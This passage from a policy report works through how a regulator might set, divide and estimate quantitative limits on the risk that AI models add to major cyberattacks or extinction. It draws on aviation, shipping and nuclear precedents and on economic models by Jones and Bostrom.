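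The public appeared to accept risks about 1,000 times as high when they were voluntary, such as those of skiing, as when they were involuntary, such as those from transporting hazardous materials. Tolerance also grew with roughly the third power of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted. People seemed to use the risk of death from disease as a standard for judging other risks. Even the risk from the Vietnam War, averaged over American society, was close to it.

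Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1978) doubted that people approve of the risks they live with. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and judge how safe each should be. The participants thought most current risks were too high. Existing risks had little relation to benefits, but the levels participants called acceptable did rise with the benefit. Starr was therefore partly right that people accept more risk for more benefit, but wrong to assume that existing risks already reflect this preference. When researchers repeated the study with a more diverse group of Americans almost 40 years later, the ranking of risks had hardly changed, and dread of involuntary and uncontrollable harms had become more influential.

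The same objection applies to the cyberattack rule. Companies keep using software even though, in the example, the probability of a major attack is 2.00% a year. Most of them have no practical alternative and have never seen the figure, so a regulator can't conclude from their continued use that they accept this risk or would accept a slightly higher one.

### Copying a number

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits. Koessler and colleagues suggest that this is why so many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. Keese and Barton report in *Risk Assessment and Its Application to Flight Safety Analysis* that Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, had long allowed at most a one-in-a-million probability of a casualty among bystanders at its hazardous tests.

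Limits for large accidents vary much more. Sandia compared them in *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey for the US Federal Railroad Administration. Koessler and colleagues took from it a range of acceptable yearly probabilities for an accident that kills 1,000 people, from one in a million down to one in 100 billion.

| Accidents that kill 1,000 people | Unacceptable above (per year) | Acceptable below (per year) |
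|---|---|---|
| Britain, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Sandia's recommendation for US rail | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

A risk of one in 10 million a year would be acceptable under the British limits and 100 times too high under the Swiss ones. Part of the 100,000-fold gap between the limits may come from how much each one covers, but nobody has shown that this explains all of it.

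Sandia based its own recommended limits on a fire-safety standard for sites that store liquefied natural gas, carefully adapting them to trains. The standard is stricter for schools and hospitals, partly because the people inside are slow to evacuate. A derailment leaves little time for anyone to evacuate, so Sandia used the stricter limit for everybody as the threshold for automatic approval. It also applied the limits to a whole route, because dividing the risk by distance would make a long route look safer than a short one with the same expected deaths. According to the survey, no mathematical model can determine whether a level of risk is acceptable.

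Copying a risk limit from another source omits the reasons for it, including the benefits that justified the original risk. *An approach to societal risk acceptance criteria and risk management* proposes limiting the most exposed person's annual risk to 2 in 10,000 from an essential activity, 1 in 100,000 from a beneficial one, and 2 in a million from a peripheral one. A general-purpose AI model could belong in any of these categories, because the same model may help a hospital diagnose patients and a company write advertisements. The choice of category alone could change the limit by a factor of up to 100.

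### How shipping regulators weigh risk against benefit

Few regulators have derived a limit from a systematic comparison of costs and benefits. The main exception is shipping, for which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, approved guidelines for such comparisons in 2002. IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment* traces the method partly to the 1988 explosion that killed 167 people on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform.

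Spouge and Skjong (2015), in *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, explain and update the limits for passenger ships. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take an industry with a good safety record and reliable data. Airline accidents killed 414 people in 2012, and Spouge and Skjong put the rate at 0.73 deaths per $1 billion of passenger revenue.
2. Multiply by the ship's revenue. A ferry with 1,000 passengers earns about $50 million a year from tickets, which gives 0.0365 deaths a year.
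3. Spread those deaths over accidents of different sizes, so that an accident ten times as deadly is ten times as rare. Accidents that kill N or more people may then happen about 0.005/N times a year.
4. Set an upper limit ten times as high as this line and a lower one a tenth as high, with ALARP between them.

For accidents that kill 100 or more people, Spouge and Skjong set the limit of intolerable risk at 5 in 10,000 a year and treat risk below 5 in a million as negligible. They intend these limits as guidelines rather than a rigid test. In the early 1990s, the airline figure was 5.1 deaths per $1 billion, seven times the later figure, so a standard based on it tightens as flying becomes safer. The standard also varies from year to year, since a few crashes can change the total.

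Revenue is a poor measure of AI's benefits. Koessler and colleagues point out that it may miss fundamental scientific advances. It can also overstate the benefit to the people at risk, because the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model, whereas a ferry's passengers pay for the trip that endangers them. A hypothetical developer with revenue of $50 billion a year would have a benchmark of about 37 deaths a year. That benchmark would double if the developer's sales doubled, even if its models became no more useful to anyone.

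### Expected losses in the cyberattack example

Suppose the regulator is considering a limit of 0.50 percentage points a year for all new models together. The expected loss is

0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million a year.

This is a minimum, because some major attacks would cost more than $10 billion. Suppose also that the new models bring benefits worth $5 billion a year. (This figure is invented too.) The benefits are then 100 times the expected loss. The two are equal only when the added probability is

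$5 billion / $10 billion = 0.5, or 50 percentage points.

A regulator who used this test alone would let AI raise the yearly probability of a major attack from 2% to 52%. The test is so permissive partly because it compares releasing the models with having no new models. Developers usually have other options, such as adding a safeguard. If a $20 million safeguard cut the increase from 0.50 to 0.10 percentage points, it would prevent $40 million in expected losses, so it would be worth buying even though the models had already passed the test.

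The test also treats one loss of $10 billion as no worse than 1,000 losses of $10 million. Ordinary insurance can cover many small losses, but a single huge one may bankrupt insurers and stop hospitals, ports and banks at the same time. A regulator who wants to reflect this can give each dollar more weight in a larger attack, as the Dutch line for industrial sites does for deaths. If the regulator treats a loss of $100 million as ordinary and makes the weight grow in proportion to the loss, each dollar of a $10 billion loss counts 100 times. The limit becomes

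Y = $5 billion / ($10 billion × 100) = 0.005, or 0.50 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on which loss counts as ordinary. If it is $1 billion, Y rises to 5 points, and if it is $10 million, Y falls to 0.05 points. Data cannot settle this choice, because it expresses how much society dislikes large disasters.

In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, Linnerooth-Bayer discusses a complaint by the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi that regulators may overreact to rare, dramatic risks and do too little about cars, diet and smoking, which kill far more people. If the aim is to save as many lives as possible for the money, each death should count equally. This argument is stronger for deaths than for the damage in the draft rule, because a simple total of that damage may leave out the real costs of a large attack's knock-on effects.

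### Asking the public

A government could ask people how much they dislike large disasters and what benefits would make up for the risk. Poll questions about AI are usually vaguer. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. This is evidence of caution, but it can't be converted into a probability, because one respondent may take "proven safe" to mean a risk of one in a thousand and another a risk of zero.

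A more useful survey would ask people to choose between specific combinations of benefits and harms, such as faster medical research with a major cyberattack every 40 years, or slower research with one every 50. The answers would still need careful interpretation, because people find small probabilities hard to compare and their answers often change much less than the probabilities do. The 1978 study avoided some of this difficulty by asking participants to rate activities against one another.

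Experts have not agreed on a method either. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to respond to 98 statements in autumn 2024. The experts generally agreed that AI thresholds should be justified, but did not agree on how. The options for justifying risk thresholds included the public's preferences, expert opinion, other industries' limits and cost-benefit analysis.

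### Limits on the risk of extinction

People can rebuild and tighten the rule after a $10 billion cyberattack, but not after an event that kills everyone. Proposed limits on the risk of such an event range from less than one in 10 billion to 97%.

One of the lowest limits comes from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War. Its physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the physicist Arthur Compton decided that the project should go ahead only if the calculated chance of this was below three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton.

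This number probably did not guide the decision. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* cites a version of Buck's account that puts the figure at one in three million, about nine times lower. Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any probability above zero. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, told Horgan it had never occurred to him that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire.

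The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone corresponds to about 7,000 expected deaths. The physicist Adrian Kent (2004) made the same kind of calculation for an American particle collider that opened in 2000. Before it opened, some people feared that it might create an exotic form of matter that would destroy the Earth. One group of physicists used astronomical evidence to argue that the probability was below 2 in 100 million. Kent noted that, with six billion people alive, this bound still allowed up to 120 expected deaths.

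Kent compared this with policy on radiation hazards and concluded that the risk of catastrophe should be at most about one in 10 billion a year. He reached that figure without giving any weight to future generations, and he thought there was a respectable case for a limit many orders of magnitude lower. Physicists also had theoretical reasons to rule out the disaster, so the actual risk was probably far below the bound. Kent objected to treating the bound as reassuring by itself. He wanted society to agree on limits before running such experiments, with help from experts who had no stake in them.

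### Jones's growth model

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, reached much higher numbers by including the benefits. In his model, successful AI raises the growth of consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year, but there is a one-time probability δ that it kills everyone immediately. Society should go ahead if

U(without AI) < (1 − δ) × U(with AI),

where U is the total well-being of present and future people, with later years discounted. The largest acceptable risk is therefore

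δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent by γ (gamma). When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much as before if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. Jones also assumes that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, based on American figures of about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption.

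For γ = 2, total well-being at a growth rate of g works out, up to a constant factor, as

U = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g).

The 7 is the highest yearly well-being that any amount of consumption can provide, compared with 6 today. The 0.02 is the sum of a 1% discount rate and a 1% yearly death rate. At 2% growth, U is 350 − 25 = 325, and at 10% growth it is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise U only to 350 and the acceptable risk only to 7.1%, because well-being is already close to its maximum.

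| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives change the results for γ = 2 and γ = 3 far more than greater wealth does. If AI halves the death rate, people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. Those extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, so they can compensate for a much larger risk of death.

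The model's result also depends heavily on the yearly risk of extinction. In a simpler version, society chooses how long to run an AI that brings 10% growth and a constant yearly risk of extinction. With γ = 1, society should run the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% a year, accepting a total risk of about one in three, but should never start it if the risk is 2% a year.

Jones does not offer any of these percentages as a policy. The model leaves out spending on safety and the possibility of waiting until the risk is lower. It also treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, a view that would lower the acceptable risk.

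### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure aging and keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

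(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life instead, the cut-off would be 33%.

Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, where waiting for a better method can make sense. When he includes progress in safety research, the best delay is often a few months to a few years, and longer if the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. He generally advises developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

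Bostrom notes that most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. The paper accounts for this by giving additional years less value in a longer life. With a curvature taken from health economics, the cut-off in the simple calculation falls only from 97% to about 93%, because the potential reward of 1,400 years is so large.

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the support for faster AI development in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the online discussion of the paper argued that its calculation had "close to zero relevance for policy" because it assumed away most of the moral and practical problems. A reply defended considering only existing people as one component of a more complex ethical view, without endorsing it as correct. The 97% is therefore the point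 at which one person's life expectancy stops increasing under generous assumptions, and no one has proposed it as a limit for a regulator.

### Why the answers differ

The premise that separates these numbers is what people lose if they refuse to take the risk.

| Source | Largest acceptable risk | What people lose by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Compton, as Buck reported | 3 in a million | The chance to build the bomb before Germany |
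| Kent | 1 in 10 billion a year, or less | Some knowledge of physics |
| Jones, γ = 2 | 4.9%, or 29% with longer lives | Faster growth, and perhaps 100 years of life each |
| Bostrom, simple calculation | 97% | About 1,360 years of life each |

In Bostrom's calculation, refusing to build superintelligence is almost as bad as extinction, because everyone now alive will die within decades anyway and the calculation counts only them. Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, assumes instead that humanity faces no looming threat that only superintelligence could avert. On that view, humanity loses little by refusing, and the acceptable risk should be considerably lower than for the collapse of a skyscraper. American building standards set the target probability of a sudden, widespread structural failure at about 7 in 10 million a year for ordinary buildings and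 1 in 10 million for hospitals.

The cut-off depends heavily on whether future generations count. Suppose that, without superintelligence, eight billion people would be alive at any time for the next million years, and that launching it now would benefit only the people alive today. The launch would offer about 11 trillion extra years of life and put 8,000 trillion at risk, so the cut-off would fall from 97% to about 0.14%.

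When Jones places more weight on the future and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because a very large number of future people would also live longer. But this result assumes that society must take the risk now or lose the benefit forever. If waiting 20 years would make the same technology much safer, later generations would lose almost nothing, and only people who died during those 20 years would miss out. The case for accepting a high risk soon therefore rests mainly on giving priority to the lives of existing people, or on doubting that a delay would make AI safer.

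### Risk without consent

Some people reject all of these calculations because they think nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent. A heart patient can agree to dangerous surgery, but a surgeon may not operate on eight billion people just because the average patient would benefit. On this view, no positive probability of extinction is acceptable unless the people at risk agree to it, however large the expected benefit.

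Spouge and Skjong report that British and American regulators dislike the term "risk acceptance" because it implies that the people exposed have agreed to the risk.

However, requiring individual consent for every risk would prohibit ordinary life. Each flight over a city imposes a tiny risk on people who never agreed to it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2003) suggested a less absolute principle, under which a person may be exposed to risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. People beneath the flight path can usually fly too, or at least benefit from an economy that depends on aviation, and they can vote for governments that regulate it.

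An extinction risk from AI would have trouble meeting even this weaker condition. Nobody can move away from it or be compensated afterwards, and most of the world's people have no vote in the countries where the leading companies are based. Bostrom's argument does expose a weakness in the demand for unanimous consent, since a ban would also harm people who are dying and might prefer to take the risk. But that weakness is a reason to find a fair way of deciding, and it doesn't entitle any company to decide for everyone.

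### Who should choose the number

Eirik Abrahamsen and Terje Aven (2012) argued that public authorities rather than the industries that create risk should set limits on it. They studied Norway's offshore oil industry, where operators set their own limits. An accident harms people other than the operator, so the level of risk that suits the company is generally too high for society. Koessler and colleagues apply the argument to AI and add that regulators have more legitimacy than companies.

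In the cyberattack example, suppose a company keeps a tenth of the $5 billion in yearly benefits as profit, or $500 million, and would have to pay only 1% of the damage from an attack, or $100 million. Releasing its models would then be profitable even if a major attack were certain every year. A company will accept more risk than a neutral comparison of society's costs and benefits would allow whenever its share of the benefits is larger than its share of the losses. If it captured very little of the benefit and paid for all the damage, it would be too cautious, but that is not the usual worry about AI companies.

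Governments have weaknesses too. They know less than companies about AI models, and they may tolerate more risk to keep ahead of a rival country or to protect a profitable industry. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. The survey did not sample the public, but a mixed process makes sense. Companies and independent researchers can explain the drawbacks of a limit and the harm it would prevent, and citizens can say which outcomes they would tolerate. An elected government should then choose the number and publish its reasons, because voters can remove the government if they disagree.

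One government has only weak authority to approve risks of harm that crosses borders. The draft rule counts damage worldwide, so a national regulator could accept risks on behalf of foreigners who receive few of the benefits. The regulator could at least consult other governments and give foreign losses the same weight as domestic ones. For extinction, fairness would require at least an international agreement.

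### The limit in the draft rule

For the running example, suppose that after such a process a government adopts the 0.50 points that came from the weighted comparison of costs and benefits. The number is as invented as the figures behind it. It covers all new models together:

> AI models released after December 31, 2026 must not together raise the yearly probability of a major cyberattack by more than 0.50 percentage points above what it would be if the only AI models available were those publicly available on that date.

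The probability may therefore rise from 2.00% to 2.50%, or from about one year in 50 to one in 40. This limit is loose by the standards of industrial safety. Spouge and Skjong value preventing a death at about $7 million, which makes a $10 billion loss equivalent to about 1,400 deaths. Under the British limit for transporting dangerous substances, an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable if its probability exceeds one in 10,000 a year, and 0.50 percentage points is 50 times that. A government could defend the difference by citing the benefits of AI and the fact that its limit covers every new model in the world, but it would have to do so openly. It could not use the same number for extinction, because adding 0.50 percentage points to the annual probability of extinction would mean 40 million expected deaths a year.

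Even this loose limit would stop the risk creep described earlier. Each of the seven hypothetical releases adds 0.08 points, so the first six would total 0.48 points and stay within the limit, but the seventh would exceed it.

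## Dividing the limit among models, developers and years

If a limit of 0.50 percentage points covers all new AI models, a developer cannot determine whether it may release a particular model without knowing how much risk the others have added. A model that adds 0.08 points is acceptable if the other developers have added 0.30 points, but unacceptable if they have added 0.45. If six companies each add 0.09 points, the total of 0.54 exceeds the limit, even though no company has added more than any other.

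Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic describing safety as "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind stating that its framework will protect society effectively only if other organizations provide similar protection. To enforce a shared limit, a regulator has to decide how much of it each developer may use.

### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aviation regulators solved a similar problem for the many systems inside one aircraft. Their limit of one in a billion per flight hour dates from the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an official guide to complying with an aircraft safety regulation, gives the British regulator's reasoning:

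1. Severe accidents happen about once in a million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them result from the design of the aircraft's systems.
3. In a new aircraft, such accidents should therefore happen less than once in 10 million hours.
4. If an aircraft has no more than 100 system failures that could be catastrophic, each may happen at most once in a billion hours.

In symbols, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

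The regulator added the last step because it found analyzing every hazard and summing the results burdensome and somewhat impractical. According to *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older European guide, nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the overall target until engineers had analyzed all its systems together. With a fixed share, the engineers who design the landing gear can check their own work without waiting for those who design the autopilot. The guide calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. If an aircraft had 300 such possible failures, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause severe accidents three times as often as the target allows.

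The FAA kept the one-in-a-billion figure when it replaced its 1988 guide in August 2024, but an estimate up to three times as high can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion. A calculation that meets the figure is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Manufacturers must also ensure that no single failure leads to a catastrophe, whatever its estimated probability. The FAA states that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations", although Ziosi and colleagues describe it as setting the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The FAA keeps the values because aircraft designed using them have been acceptably safe in service.

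The method doesn't transfer directly to AI, because aviation's limit applies to each hour of flight. A new manufacturer gets the same one-in-a-billion limit as Boeing without reducing Boeing's. If airlines fly twice as much, the limit permits twice as many accidents. A cap on the total yearly probability of a cyberattack does not grow with the number of AI developers or the use of their models, so a larger share for one developer leaves less for the rest.

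### Five developers over several years

Suppose that five developers make models capable of adding noticeably to the risk of a major cyberattack. (The number is invented, like the other AI figures in this section.) Equal division gives each of them

0.50 / 5 = 0.10 percentage points.

The model under review adds 0.08 points, so it fits within its developer's share and leaves 0.02 for the developer's other models.

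The share has to cover all of a developer's new models together. If it applied to each model separately, a developer with four releases could add 0.40 points. The regulator could instead allow 0.025 points per model, but developers would then have a reason to combine several small updates into one release.

The limit of 0.50 percentage points applies to the total rise in the yearly probability, so a model still in use next year continues to take up part of it. A developer that has used its whole share must therefore withdraw an old model or improve its safeguards before releasing another that adds risk. If the regulator granted a new 0.50 points every year, the yearly probability could reach 4.50% after five years instead of the permitted 2.50%.

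Moving the baseline date can unintentionally increase the total risk allowed. If the new baseline includes 0.30 points of risk from models released since 2026, the regulator has to cut the limit to 0.20 points to keep the ceiling at 2.50%.

### When to add probabilities

Dividing 0.50 by five assumes that the five shares add up to 0.50 again. For independent risks, this is not exactly true. If each of n models has a probability p of leading to a major attack, the probability that at least one of them does is

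1 − (1 − p)^n.

Here 1 − p is the chance that one model does not lead to an attack, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that none of n models does.

| Probability for each model | Sum for five models | Probability of at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.499% |
| 2% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 50% | 41% |
| 30% | 150% | 83% |

The sum is too high because it counts a year twice if two models both lead to attacks in it. As long as the sum is below 10%, the overstatement is less than a twentieth of the sum, which is far smaller than the error in any estimate of AI risk. The probabilities in the draft rule are small enough that a regulator can add them and ignore the overstatement.

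### Shared flaws and interchangeable models

Real models may not be independent. The FAA warns aircraft manufacturers about assuming that systems are independent. It tells them to look for events, such as a fire or a burst tire, that could disable several systems at once, and for design and maintenance errors that affect both a system and its backup.

AI developers rely on backup safeguards. Suppose a criminal has to get past both a model's refusals and a separate filter, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If the same trick defeats both, they fail together once in 100 attempts, which is 100 times as often as a developer that assumed independence would have estimated.

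A flaw shared by several developers' models raises the probability of an attack less than independent flaws would, but it can cause larger losses in a single year. Suppose all five models have the same flaw, and there is a 0.10% chance a year that criminals discover it and use it for major attacks. The probability of at least one major attack then rises by about 0.10 percentage points instead of 0.50. However, criminals who find the flaw can exploit all five models, perhaps causing five $10 billion attacks in the same year. Expected damage is $50 million a year, the same as with five independent flaws. A limit on the probability of a $10 billion attack therefore makes the shared flaw look five times safer than it is, unless the regulator also limits the probability of much larger losses.

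Models can also be interchangeable, as in the earlier example of two companies. If each of five such models would add 0.10 points on its own, all five together would still add 0.10 points.

When models have safeguards, an additional model can add risk even if it gives criminals no new ability, because it gives them another chance to obtain that ability. Suppose an unprotected model would add 0.20 points, and each developer's safeguards have an independent 10% chance of failing completely during the year. One protected model adds 0.02 points on average. With five, the chance that at least one set of safeguards fails is 41%, so together they add 0.082 points. Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for a hacker who can enter a network through either a deceptive email or a software flaw.

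In all these examples, the sum of the separate increases is at least as large as the actual combined increase, so a regulator who adds them errs on the side of caution. The sum can be too low when two models can together do something that neither can do alone, because neither developer's estimate includes that risk. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for monitoring AI risk continuously, similarly requires that if a system is riskier than the sum of its components, the difference must also fit within the overall limit. A cautious regulator would hold back part of the 0.50 points for combinations of models, but the running example leaves this out to keep the numbers simple.

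### Equal shares, usage, queues and markets

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a risk limit as a budget that one developer divides among its models' capabilities. A developer that wants to improve a model's coding might assign more of the budget to cyber risk, after consulting experts and considering the expected benefits. Managers within one company can agree on this division, but rival companies have no reason to agree on how to divide a limit among themselves, so a regulator has to impose a method.

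Giving each developer an equal share of the limit is the simplest method and the hardest to manipulate, provided the regulator counts a company and its subsidiaries as one developer. The main objection is that this method doesn't account for benefits. A developer with a million users gets the same share as one with a billion, and may leave most of it unused.

Equal shares also have to shrink from 0.10 points to 0.083 when a sixth developer arrives. A company that runs its models on its own servers can reduce its risk to fit the smaller share by restricting access, but a company can't do this if it has published the weights of a model that uses its full 0.10 points. The other five developers would then have to divide the remaining 0.40 points, and would get 0.08 each instead of 0.083 because of a release they had no part in.

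Dividing the limit in proportion to usage would make it more like aviation's limit per flight hour. A developer responsible for 60% of all use would get 0.30 points. This makes some sense, because people mostly use products that benefit them. But a newcomer has no users, so it would get no share and couldn't release a product to attract them. Established companies could inflate their usage by giving their services away, and nobody can count how often people run open-weight models on their own computers. Dividing the limit according to benefit would be fairer in principle, but the regulator would have to compare benefits as different as faster drug discovery and cheaper customer service.

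Under a first-come, first-served rule, the regulator approves releases until the 0.50 points run out. The seventh of the releases described earlier would push the total over the limit, although it might be the most useful, or might be late only because its developer spent six months improving the safeguards. Developers would anticipate this and hurry, so the rule would encourage a race that a safety regulator should want to prevent. A few early open-weight releases could also use up most of the limit permanently.

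Tradable allowances would let developers correct a poor initial division. The regulator could issue 50 allowances of 0.01 points each and require a developer to hold eight for a model that adds 0.08 points. Suppose one company can reduce its model's added risk by 0.04 points for $10 million, while another would lose $100 million in profit without an extra 0.04 points. If the first company makes the reduction and sells four allowances to the second for $50 million, both gain and the total permitted risk stays the same.

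The United States began a market of this kind for sulfur dioxide from power plants in 1995. Instruments in a plant's chimney can measure sulfur dioxide, but an AI model's added risk is an estimate. A developer that lowered its estimate by 0.04 points would have four allowances to sell without having made anyone safer. A rich company could also buy allowances just to keep competitors out. And a trade can raise the actual total risk if the seller withdraws a model that only duplicated others and the buyer releases one with a new ability.

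Open-weight models need special treatment under any of these methods. Anterola and colleagues propose multiplying a model's expected harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases it. The factor is 1 for a service open to the public, less for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. If the factor for open weights were 2, a model that would add 0.04 points as a service open to the public would count as adding 0.08 points when released with open weights.

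A multiplier accounts for the size of the risk but not its duration. An online service could hold allowances for a year at a time, while an open-weight model would need permanent ones. Supporters of open models could fairly object that this penalizes releases that let researchers and small companies work without a large developer's permission. Those benefits may justify giving an open-weight model a larger share of the limit, but its risk should still be recorded as permanent.

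For the running example, equal shares are the least bad choice. They don't require the regulator to measure benefits, and they don't reward developers for rushing. The regulator can recalculate them once a year, after deducting the risk from open-weight models that nobody can withdraw. The first year's rule for each developer is:

> The models that a developer releases after December 31, 2026 must not together raise the yearly probability of a major cyberattack by more than 0.10 percentage points above what it would be if the only AI models available were those publicly available on that date.

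The limit of 0.50 points for all developers together still applies, because models from different companies may be more dangerous in combination.

### Adding up different harms from one model

The model that adds 0.08 points to the probability of a major cyberattack might also help terrorists build a biological weapon. If a regulator sets a separate limit for each of five harms, a model that reaches 90% of every limit passes, although its total risk may be much higher than that of a model that slightly exceeds one limit and fails.

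AI companies mostly judge each risk separately. Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies' safety frameworks often omit criteria for total risk or leave them implicit. By contrast, Koessler and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to be acceptable for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring.

Companies have good reasons for not producing a total. The FAA could merge its three limits for rocket launches because it measures all three hazards in casualties. AI harms include financial losses, deaths, discrimination and loss of public trust, and researchers can estimate some of these much better than others. One harm can also make another more likely. Companies also rely on capability thresholds, and nobody can add an ability to automate cyberattacks to an ability to help a novice make a pathogen.

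A regulator could convert all harms into one unit, but the result would depend on the weights it chose. Suppose a model adds 0.08 percentage points to the yearly probability of a $10 billion cyberattack and 0.01 percentage points to that of a biological attack that kills 5,000 people. The expected cyber loss is $8 million a year. At $7 million per death, the value used earlier for shipping, the expected biological loss is $3.5 million a year, so the cyber risk looks more serious. At the $20 million per death implied by California's definition of a catastrophe, the expected biological loss is $10 million a year, so the biological risk looks more serious.

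A total also cannot replace the separate limits. *CENTRY* divides an AI system's risk among its data, hardware and models, and notes that an unused allowance in one part can mask an excess in another. Similarly, a model with almost no cyber risk could pass a test of total risk despite giving substantial help to terrorists. The AI Act's double test avoids this problem, but someone must still judge the total.

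### Offsetting an increase

Some risk managers allow a reduction in one risk to offset an increase in another. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), the Malaysian edition of an international standard, describes a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which the risk from one source may increase if the risk from other sources falls by at least as much. The French railway principle GAMAB allows the same kind of offsetting within a new rail system.

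Suppose a developer's share of the limit is 0.10 points, but its model adds 0.14 points to the probability of a major cyberattack. The developer offers to pay for a security program for hospitals and ports that would lower the probability by 0.05 points, which would bring the net increase to 0.09 points, within its share. The draft rule already counts people's use of the model itself to defend computer systems, but this offset would also give the developer credit for a program unrelated to the model.

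If the estimates are right, the public is better off than it would be with a model that added 0.10 points and no security program. But the estimates are hard to check. The hospitals might have improved their security anyway, in which case the developer deserves no credit. Criminals may start using the model within days, while a port may take a year to replace its software. The people protected may also be different from the people put at risk. That matters more for a biological weapon, whose victims gain nothing from safer ports, than for cyberattacks on the whole economy.

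Standards Malaysia notes that an organization may apply different criteria to financial risks and risks to human life. An AI regulator could reasonably go further and accept offsets only within the same category of harm. It should also require the protection to be working before the model is released and to last as long as the model is available. For an online service, the regulator can enforce this by suspending the model if the developer stops funding the protection. If the developer has published the weights, the risk remains after the money runs out, so the developer should have to fund the protection permanently in advance or get no credit for it.

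## Estimating how much a model adds

Every calculation so far is based on the assumption that the hypothetical AI model adds 0.08 percentage points to the yearly probability of a major cyberattack. A developer under the draft rule would have to estimate this increase, which nobody can observe. Whether or not an attack occurred in the year after release, the outcome would not prove whether the model had raised the probability.

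Nuclear engineers deal with rare accidents by splitting them into steps and estimating each one, as in the example of the backup generators. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to AI with risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI model could lead to harm, with a probability or quantity at each step.

### From a scenario to a probability

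The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists from cybersecurity give 560 combinations, so analysts drop the unrealistic ones and keep a small set to represent the rest.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the steps that must succeed in an attempt, and the harm if they all do.
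3. Estimate each of these for attackers who don't use language models, from crime statistics, incident reports and past cases.
4. For each part of the scenario, choose a test of AI ability that bears on it.
5. Ask experts how that part would change if attackers had an AI model with a given test result.
6. Combine the estimates into a yearly probability or an expected loss.

Most of the effort goes into linking a model's test results to a criminal group's chance of success. Murray and colleagues take a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and rank its tasks by difficulty. They ask experts to imagine an AI model that reliably solves every task up to a certain difficulty and usually fails at anything harder. The experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with this model would be to complete a particular step of the attack. They do this for about five levels of difficulty, and the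 analysts fill in the levels between. A developer can then use a new model's test results to look up the matching estimate instead of assembling the experts again.

The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons, and then revise their answers. Each answer gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the range contains the true value. A computer then draws a value from the range for each part of the scenario, combines the values, and repeats this many thousands of times to produce a range for the total.

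A much simplified risk model for the draft rule might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Part of the scenario | Without the new model | With it |
|---|---|---|
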